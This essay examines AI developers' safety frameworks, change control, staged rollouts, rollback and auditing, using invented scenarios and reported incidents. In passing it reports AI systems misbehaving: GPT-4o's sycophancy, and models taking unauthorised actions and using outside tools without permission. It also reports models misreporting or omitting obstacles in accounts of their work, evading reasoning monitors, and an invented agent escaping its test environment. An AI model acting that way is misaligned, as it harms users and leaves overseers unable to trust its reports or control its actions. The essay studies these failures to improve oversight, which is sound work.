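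Compute is a poor measure of danger, and adding a tool or weakening a filter would not have set off either trigger. But nobody had to decide whether a model was dangerous before deciding to test it, and the time limit kept small updates from accumulating indefinitely without a test.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, relies more on the company's judgement. Anthropic must publish:

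- a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes the position on a date up to 30 days before publication;
- a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public;
- a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has already analysed in public.

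The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The 30 days start from the company's own determination, so if the company takes three months to recognise the risk, the public may wait four months.

The second and third triggers also use different criteria. Anthropic looks at risk for internal models, which can rise because a model has gained more access, but at capability for public models. If Anthropic gave a public model new permissions, neither trigger would clearly apply, because it would not be deploying a more capable model.

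Anthropic has also changed which models it compares a new public model with. Under version 3.0, from February, it used those in the latest Risk Report. It now uses any whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Suppose the models in the last Risk Report score 100 on some scale, and "significantly" means 20% more. Anthropic then releases a model that scores 115, with a system card that analyses its risks, followed by one that scores 125. The second model would have needed an analysis under the February wording, because it is 25% ahead of the models in the Risk Report, but it doesn't under the current wording, because it is only 9% ahead of the first. This weakens the requirement less than it seems to, because Anthropic has still published an analysis of the first model and usually publishes a system card for the second. But even a brief analysis can now make a model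 the new point of comparison.

Anthropic's policy allows it to report changes to its safeguards after making them. If it departs from the practices in a Risk Report, it must record noteworthy changes and generally disclose them in a later Risk Report. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. A change made just after one report's cutoff date could take about seven months to appear in the next. Chemical plants have to review a change before they make it. Anthropic may well do the same internally, but its policy does not commit it to doing so for safeguards.

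OpenAI's triggers cover more kinds of change. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing report on safeguards addresses the resulting risk. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents for internal use that substantially advance the frontier. They also include significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as publishing its weights or adding major features, if an earlier report no longer reasonably applies as a result. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

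The last example is incremental updates and smaller copies of a model "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is a little circular, since OpenAI has to test an update to learn that its capability has jumped. OpenAI also says that a model retrained or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That was reasonable in 2025, when the original model would not have been very dangerous even without its refusals. This guidance doesn't cover models retrained from one already rated High or Critical.

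OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, partly closes this gap. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has changed. For models covered by EU law, it will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for instance by more training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. Every six months it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The first exception does not account for weakened safeguards, although the "materially undermined" test should cover serious cases. Under the last exception,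 customers may be left using an old model whose report is out of date.

The public may not see the analysis even when these rules cover a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publishes results for "major deployments", a term it does not define.

Google's triggers depend mainly on capability. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, called for a risk assessment when Google first released a new frontier model, and for another if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The tracked levels that Google added in April 2026 make some assessments happen earlier. They help with gradual improvement because a model has more thresholds to reach, but they help less with changes that don't affect its capabilities, such as a weaker filter.

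### Keeping a safety case current

A developer can make these decisions more easily if it records the conditions under which each piece of evidence was valid. Suppose a safety case claims that amateurs cannot get instructions for a weapon from a chatbot. Its evidence is that testers spent 500 hours attacking version 7 of the filter, in single chats, with the memory turned off. When another team proposes to turn the memory on, anyone can see that the evidence would no longer support the claim. The developer can then repeat that one test and leave the rest of the case alone. If the developer records only that "the filter passed red teaming", somebody has to reconstruct the conditions, and they may not bother under deadline pressure.

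OpenAI has committed to something like this. When it accepts a model's risk under its governance framework, it documents its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid. This is probably the most useful commitment on change control in any of the three companies' frameworks. It would be more useful if OpenAI published the conditions, because outsiders could then notice when one occurred.

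OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. Checking before a run continues makes sense, since the model changes throughout the run and may already be using tools. How much the requirement achieves will depend on whether weak documentation can stop a run.

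Keeping a safety case current takes work, and staff may just change the version number on the front page. An outdated case can be worse than none if people rely on it, as they did with the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. As a safeguard, the developer can require whoever proposes a change to the model to list the claims it affects, and have someone from another team check the list.

### Five changes and who would hear about them

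An invented company sells an assistant that answers questions, writes code and handles email. For every proposed change, its safety team asks four questions:

1. Does the new part meet a written specification that covers everything the old part did for safety? If so, the team runs its standard tests and approves the change.
2. If not, which hazards and which claims in the safety case depend on the part? The team tests those again before release.
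3. Does the change give the model more ability, authority or users, or remove a check on it? If so, the team redoes the hazard analysis for the affected function.
4. How far has the whole service moved since its last full assessment? If the model's scores have risen by more than 18% in total, or six months have passed, the team carries out a new full assessment.

The company moves the model to new chips without changing its weights. The specification requires the model to give matching answers to 10,000 stored prompts. It does, so the standard tests are enough. If the new chips had used less precise arithmetic and some answers had changed, the team would have gone on to the second question.

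The company wants to replace its filter for biological questions with one that costs half as much and annoys fewer students. The old filter's test results don't show how well the new one works, so testers attack the new filter as hard as they attacked the old one. The company releases it only if it resists these attacks at least as well as the old one did.

**The assistant will now send email without asking the user.** This is the change most like the one to MCAS. The team finds that a hostile email could contain instructions to forward private files, and the user would no longer have a chance to stop the assistant from following them. The team therefore limits unapproved messages to people the user has already written to, bars attachments and tests the new arrangement.

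Each of a model's last six small updates raised its coding score by 3% and looked harmless. Together they raised it by about 19% (1.03⁶ ≈ 1.19), which is over the limit, so the team carries out a full assessment before releasing the sixth.

A company plans to use a new and much more capable model as an internal researcher that runs experiments for days without supervision. The model gets a full assessment before this use begins, even though the company has no plans to sell it.

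The next table shows what would happen if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google made the same changes and did only what its framework requires. It leaves out legal duties.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cheaper filter | Disclosure afterwards, generally in a later Risk Report, if noteworthy | Internal review if the old safeguards report no longer applies | No clear trigger, since ability is unchanged |
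| Email without approval | No clear trigger | Internal review if it counts as a significant new feature and outdates a report | Assessment only if it counts as a meaningful new capability |
| Sixth small update | Published analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Internal review if the gain is unexpectedly significant | Assessment only if the gain is material |
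| Internal researcher | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Internal review if it substantially advances the frontier | Assessment if it reaches a tracked or critical level |

Of the five changes, only the internal researcher would clearly lead to a published analysis, and only at Anthropic. The new chips don't need a public report. The other three are more troubling, because each could make the service more dangerous and the public might not be told at the time.

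The companies often do more than their frameworks require. They usually publish a system card with a new model, and an internal review can prevent harm even if it is never published. Publishing an analysis of every new filter would also help attackers. But outsiders cannot check that an unpublished review took place. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish a short notice whenever they weaken a safeguard or let a model act without approval. In it, the company would state that a review took place, who approved the change and which earlier claims it affected.

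### Testing every change or letting small changes add up

Suppose a full assessment takes three weeks and a company makes 40 changes a year. Assessing every change in turn would take 120 weeks. The company could run some assessments in parallel, but few people are qualified to judge whether a model's advice on growing viruses would work. Staff who have to test everything also tend to test it badly, as Anthropic found when it assessed models every three months.

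Delay can also be unsafe. If a new jailbreak is spreading online, a company should not wait three weeks to block it. It makes sense to let staff tighten a safeguard immediately and review the change within a few days, but to require a review before they loosen one. The later review is still necessary because a filter written in a hurry may also block people who need help.

But a company that skips reviews may have to do them all at once. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused much of the work on its research computers and reviewed it piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. It said this was very costly and delayed its research.

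Small changes can add up to a large one even when each is too small for tests to detect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of difficult prompts, and each update multiplies that rate by 1.05. After 15 updates the rate is 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 1% to 1.05%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to test each version on about 640,000 prompts. To have the same chance of detecting the whole rise, it would need only about 2,000 prompts for each version. A team that always compares a new version with the one before it will therefore probably never detect the drift, though it could do so with far fewer prompts by comparing the new version with the last fully assessed one.

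This is a reason to test in several layers. OpenAI runs automated tests before each deployment its framework covers and adds slower, more expensive studies when they seem necessary. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also checked that its safeguards still stopped every jailbreak found in earlier rounds of testing. Such checks take little enough effort to repeat after almost any change. But they only find problems that are already known, so OpenAI also had testers look for new ones.

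To compare a changed model with an old version, the company has to keep the old version in working order. The test can also become unreliable over time. OpenAI worried that Astra might have come across the answers to a public hacking test, so it built a new test from 20 newer security flaws and ran both Astra and an older model on it. A company that replaces an unreliable test should run its last fully assessed version on the new one, because otherwise it has no baseline for the changed model.

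The comparison also detects only the kinds of failure that the tests cover. Setting a firm date for the next full assessment helps catch some of the others, because the team must then look for new hazards even when every score is steady. Chemical plants can wait up to five years between full assessments, but six months is probably already long for a service that changes every few weeks. A developer that finds even six-monthly assessments too expensive could make fewer changes.

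## Releasing an update in stages and withdrawing it

Testers can check an update only in the situations they think of, and users soon find others. A developer can limit the harm from problems testing missed by giving the update to a few people first, watching how it behaves and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

### A rollout plan

The invented company from the previous section has assessed a change that lets its email assistant write to a user's existing contacts without asking. The company plans to release the change in five stages.

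| Stage | Who gets the update | Shortest time | The rollout stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nobody: the new version repeats 50,000 stored tasks with a dummy email tool | 1 day | More than five messages would have gone to the wrong person |
| Internal use | 500 employees | 1 week | An email goes to a stranger or reveals something private |
| Limited release | 2,000 customers who volunteer | 2 weeks | As for internal use |
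| Comparison | A random 1% of users, while another random 1% keep the old version | 1 week | An email goes to a stranger, or complaints reach twice the old version's rate |
| Wider release | 10% of users, then half, then everyone | 2 days each | As for the comparison |

The company stops the rollout if even one email goes to a stranger at any stage after the replay. The software should make such an email impossible, so one case means that a control measure has failed. Some users complain about every version, so for complaints the company has to compare the rates for the two versions. It runs both in the same week so that a holiday or a news story affects both groups of users equally.

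The company writes these limits down before the first stage because a team that wants to launch can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad number. It also lets the engineer on duty stop the rollout without asking anyone. Carlucci and colleagues could not find this authority in AI developers' public documents.

The choice of first users affects what the company learns. Volunteers write detailed comments, but they tend to be enthusiasts. Vetted organisations are unlikely to misuse a model, so their use shows little about how other people will misuse it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to find common faults, but not those that are rare or slow to appear. Sometimes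 a government influences the choice. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers cleared by the US government.

Withdrawing an update needs testing too. The company has to restore the old weights along with the system prompt, filters and tool permissions that went with them. It also has to handle anything the new version left behind, such as notes in the assistant's memory that the old version misreads. During the comparison stage, engineers can move some test users back to the old version and measure how long it takes.

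Sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the update. If an update adds an email permission but also blocks a jailbreak that has since spread online, withdrawing the whole update would let attackers use the jailbreak again. The company should therefore be able to switch off the email permission alone.

### How large the first stage must be

A company needs about 3*N* conversations in the first stage to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in *N* conversations. This follows from the same 3/*n* rule used for clean test runs.

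Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and gives the update to 1% of its users, who have a million of them.

| The harm occurs once in | Conversations needed | Time needed | Time needed if staff learn of 1 case in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 300 days |
| 10 million | 30 million | 30 days | 8 years |

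The last column is the realistic one if the company relies on complaints, because most people who get a bad answer don't report it. Better detection helps more than a somewhat larger stage. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, a monitor that catches half the cases would cut the wait from 300 days to six.

One case rarely proves that the update is to blame, since the old version may cause the same harm. The company then has to compare two groups. If a rare event happens at rate *p₀* with the old version and *p₁* with the new one, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

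*n ≈ 8(p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²*

If users complain about 1 in 10,000 conversations with the old version, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level requires about 240,000 conversations in each group, which takes six hours. Detecting a 10% rise requires about 17 million, which takes 17 days.

When a harm depends on the person, the company should count users rather than chats, because repeated chats with one lonely person are not independent trials.

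Adding users to a trial can't make up for ending it too early. If people become dependent on a chatbot in the third week, a two-day trial will miss it even with ten million users. A longer, smaller stage also does less damage. At 100 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would happen 1,000 times a day after a full release but ten times a day in a 1% stage.

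None of this arithmetic helps if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2025.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. An update in late April made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, and in more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

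The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data. In the last phase of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often reward agreement, so this signal probably favoured agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

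OpenAI then reviewed the updated model in several ways:

- **Offline tests**, which use stored questions to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and also covered subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
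- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to look for.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update, relying on the positive reaction in the A/B test, and later called this "the wrong call".

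The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. This was a sensible response, since the prompt change protected users during the slower rollback. But OpenAI did its closest monitoring after all its users had the update. If it had monitored for the same two days with only 1% of users on the update, far fewer people would have received bad advice, although OpenAI would also have had fewer public complaints to learn from.

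OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce such updates in future and explain their known limitations.

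Checking the hazard log before release is the step of a safety management system most likely to have caught the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. A log entry for sycophancy would have shown that no release test covered it. Training on people's ratings was a known cause of flattery, so anyone asking which hazards the new reward signal might affect would have had good reason to look at that entry.

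Risk acceptance was a second chance to catch the problem. OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have delayed the launch for a few days while staff read a sample of conversations from the A/B test. That would have been much less disruptive than a rollback. The new rule on blocking launches should help, provided managers are willing to use it when all the metrics are good.

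### Grok in July 2025

The antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok came instead from a change to some code that ran before Grok received a post from X, the social network. xAI made the change at about 11 pm on 7 July and accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI blamed after testing different versions of the prompt. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. As a result, Grok tended to join in when a user posted something hateful.

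GPT-4o and Grok had both become too ready to go along with users. Tests of the new GPT-4o could have found the sycophancy because training had put it into the weights. xAI (2025) describes testing each new model alone and then again with Grok's system prompt and tools. This is good practice, but the instructions that caused Grok's fault were added after those tests, through a change to other code.

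This was mainly a failure of change control, and xAI had already had a warning in May 2025, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what checks the company had introduced. Reviewing edits to the prompt file would not have been enough in July if other code could still add text afterwards. A stronger control would compare all the instructions reaching the model with the approved version, and stop the system from running if they differ.

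xAI also took longer than necessary to stop the harm. Its staff noticed the bad posts on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but they did not switch Grok off on X until 3:13 pm. A limit fixed in advance would have reversed that order, because they did not need to know the cause before switching it off. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions, tested Grok on simulations of the posts that had provoked it, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and said it would publish the new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, but only if the published prompt is everything the model receives.

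### OpenAI's halted release of September 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had begun to catch some problems before they reached the public. In July it gave a limited group of employees a model designed for long, open-ended tasks and monitored the model's behaviour. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that this revealed unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI described some of the incidents as potentially "high severity", according to GMX, and paused the model's internal deployment. It then built new tests from the incidents and restored limited access. An internal stage should work this way, although it still exposed employees and the company's own systems to risk.

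The next halt came earlier, before release. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest than the previous version about which actions it had taken, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

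These faults make each other worse, because a user who gets a false account of an agent's work is unlikely to discover that the agent exceeded its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) also reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

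Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff reported that OpenAI was dropping the release and would work on the safety of later models. Later events fit Zeff's description better. On 26 October OpenAI published safety results for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its next Astra release was GPT-6.2, in mid-November.

The newer model did not clearly solve the honesty problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The omissions may be less serious than the dishonesty that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but an outsider who knows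 only that one model failed and the other passed cannot tell what standard a model must meet. OpenAI could solve this by publishing the limits it sets before testing begins.

Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily correct the underlying fault. A developer therefore needs fresh tests for the next version. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that groups of AI agents can behave differently depending on their size. A fault that occurs only when thousands of agents interact may not appear in a first stage with fifty, so the developer should keep its stopping limits in force after the release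 has reached everyone.

### What a withdrawal cannot undo

A developer can withdraw a model only from computers it controls. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed publishing a model's weights so that it could run more safety tests. Its chief executive explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). Publishing a corrected version later does not remove the faulty one from anyone's computer. A developer can first offer the model on its own servers for a few months, which will reveal many ordinary faults. This will reveal less about what people do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so the developer has to try both itself before publishing the weights.

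Withdrawing an update also does not undo actions already taken. Restoring the old version of an email assistant does not unsend messages the new version sent. Similarly, OpenAI's return to the previous model did not reverse the decision of anyone who had left a job on GPT-4o's advice. If a company switches off an agent halfway through moving a customer's files, the files may end up in two places. The rollback plan should cover unfinished tasks and describe how to find and warn the people affected.

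Business customers create another difficulty because they build products around the behaviour of a particular version. A hospital that has tested its software with version 7 may not want to be switched to version 8 overnight, so developers often keep old versions available. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault in version 7, removing it at once could break the products of customers still using it. It helps to agree in advance which faults justify immediate removal and which allow customers a few weeks to move. Customers whose work cannot stop should have a second version they have already tested.

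Stopping a public release does not stop internal deployment, so a decision to halt a model should list which uses must end, including internal use, training and access by outside testers. OpenAI's July pause covered internal deployment, which shows that a company can halt internal use when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

### Retiring an old model

Retiring a model is a form of withdrawal that the developer can prepare for, but it can still go wrong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o's personality. A hazard analysis of the retirement should have included this form of dependence.

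A developer withdrawing a model should announce the date early, find out which customers still use the model, and test how well their most important tasks work on its successor. It should also check that no internal tool, such as a monitor or a filter, still relies on the old model. After the last user has left, it makes sense to keep a protected copy of the weights with the matching system prompt and filters, because investigators may need to rerun an incident that comes to light months later. The hazard log should stay readable, and someone has to copy every hazard the successor shares into the successor's log.

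## Auditing the system and testing whether it works

Busy staff may skip safety steps even when a company's hazard log, rule for reviewing changes and rollout plan are well designed. Managers often find out late, because people who skip a step rarely report it. Companies therefore need audits, in which people who are not responsible for the work check whether staff follow the safety practices and whether the practices are good enough.

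### Compliance, adequacy and product safety

An audit can test compliance (whether staff followed the procedures), adequacy (whether the procedures would control the hazards if everyone followed them) or product safety (whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use). It is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

Suppose the invented company with the escaping coding agent requires the owner of each control measure to confirm in writing, after every change, that the measure still works. An auditor finds every confirmation on file, so the company has complied with its procedure. But the procedure is inadequate if the owners only look at a settings page before they sign. Even if they test each measure properly, the next agent may be able to do something that none of the measures was designed to stop.

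A product can also be safe when the argument for its safety is poor. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

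METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see which faults Anthropic corrected only after an outsider pointed them out.

### Internal, customer and independent audits

In an internal audit, employees from another part of the company check the safety management system. They know the company's systems, can visit at any time and can see almost everything. But their careers depend on the managers they are judging, so it helps if they report to the board rather than the head of research. The US rule for chemical plants requires a compliance audit at least every three years. The employer must document its response to each finding and keep the two most recent audit reports, so readers can compare them to see whether a fault has recurred.

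In a customer audit, a buyer inspects a supplier, as an airline might inspect the workshop that repairs its engines. A hospital that builds software on an AI model could ask the developer how it tests new versions and how much warning it gives before withdrawing old ones. Customers know best how they use the product, but most are too small to demand much access, and they have little reason to ask about dangers to other people.

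Independent auditors are more credible to the public, but they start with less knowledge, see mainly what the company shows them and often depend on it for their fees. A developer also needs internal audits, because many faults are easier to find from inside. For example, an internal auditor could have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters by listing every route by which people reach the model and checking whether the filters covered each one.

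Auditors also learn a lot from staff who report breaches. Anthropic promises to investigate such reports promptly, correct what it finds and document the outcome. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will promptly notify its board and may also tell the public. An auditor can check this by tracing a few old reports from submission to outcome. The auditor can also ask ten randomly chosen engineers how they would report a breach. If most of them don't know, a lack of reports is not reassuring.

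### Tracing one hazard from the log to a working control

Auditors draw on documents, interviews, observation and their own tests. They should give the most weight to what they see for themselves. The invented log entry H-014 shows how this works. It covers the agent's escape from its test environment, and one of its control measures, M-24, is a monitor that ends the session if the agent contacts an outside address. An auditor could trace it as follows:

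1. Read the log entry and check that somebody with the right authority had accepted the risk on every day that tests ran.
2. Read the hazard analysis behind the entry and check that M-24 addresses one of the causes in it.
3. Find the written requirement for the monitor. If it says only "detect escapes quickly", nobody can test it. "End the session within five seconds" is testable.
4. Ask an engineer to show the monitor running, and compare its version and settings with those in the log. Then ask whether the company has other test environments, and look at those too.
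5. Choose a day without warning, have a tester contact an outside address, and time the response.
6. Ask the person on duty what they do when the monitor ends a session, and compare the answer with the procedure.
7. List the changes to the environment since the last recorded test of M-24, and check that somebody retested it after each one.

An auditor who always starts from the hazard log will never discover a hazard that is missing from it. So the auditor should also take some real events from the activity log, such as an agent's strange request to a server, and check whether the hazard log has an entry that covers each one.

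Auditors cannot trace every entry in the log, so they should check all the hazards with the most severe consequences and sample the rest. A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem but will often miss a rare lapse, which may involve the worst hazard in the log. If 20 of 200 closed hazards lack proper evidence, a random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only five lack evidence, the chance falls to about 41%. The auditor must choose the sample, because the company would choose entries with good evidence.

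### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how independent audits of AI developers could work. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. They argue that testing a model alone is not enough, because a model can lead to harm even if the company never releases it. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

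The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They do not measure how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still produce a damning report on the developer.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
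| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less on trust and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor has enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

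An auditor might need to examine the model's internals, the training process, governance records and the company's allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site, or an AI system could summarise them.

For H-014, an AAL-1 auditor might test the one environment that the company offers and read the company's account of the others. An AAL-2 auditor could interview the test team and read the minutes of the meeting at which the company accepted the risk. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company had no secret test environment, which is much harder and probably means accounting for all the company's computing power. After a review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

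Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing areas such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. This suits AI better than an annual certificate, which can be out of date within weeks.

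Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well in alignment tests may simply have learned to do well in them. Cotra thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the investigators as well as the company, and competitors could copy methods that work.

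This argument is persuasive about the largest question, whether a model is safe enough, but less so about a safety management system, much of which consists of precise claims. An auditor can find out today whether a monitor ends a session within five seconds, whether a named person accepted a risk and whether anyone tested the new filter before release. Developers can let outsiders check such things before there is a science of loss of control, and several of the failures of 2026 were of this ordinary kind.

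### Anthropic's two outside checks

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its safety policy. Under the policy, this review covers compliance, not outcomes. The reviewer might check that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board, but would not have to judge whether its conclusions were right. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

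External review of Risk Reports goes further, because the reviewer judges the evidence and the reasoning and can disagree with the conclusions. Anthropic aims to make this normal practice, but the policy makes it compulsory only when a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make this judgement.

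The Trust can also request a review at any time, though that review may stay private.

Requiring both conditions makes some sense, since outsiders can check an open report themselves. But a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold needs no outside review, and Anthropic decides which side of the threshold a model is on. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This makes it unclear whether the rule applies, because the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no current model has done so. Treating the review as compulsory from now on would better fit the rule's purpose.

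In a full review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They also say where they disagree and what would reduce the risk further. They must keep confidential details secret but are otherwise free to criticise the company.

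Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before outside reviewers comment on it. Their criticism can therefore embarrass the company or change its next decision, but usually comes too late to change the current one. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

### METR's reviews in the autumn of 2026

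METR's recent work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But a right of veto weakens even the reviews that are published, because the public cannot know how many others a company has blocked.

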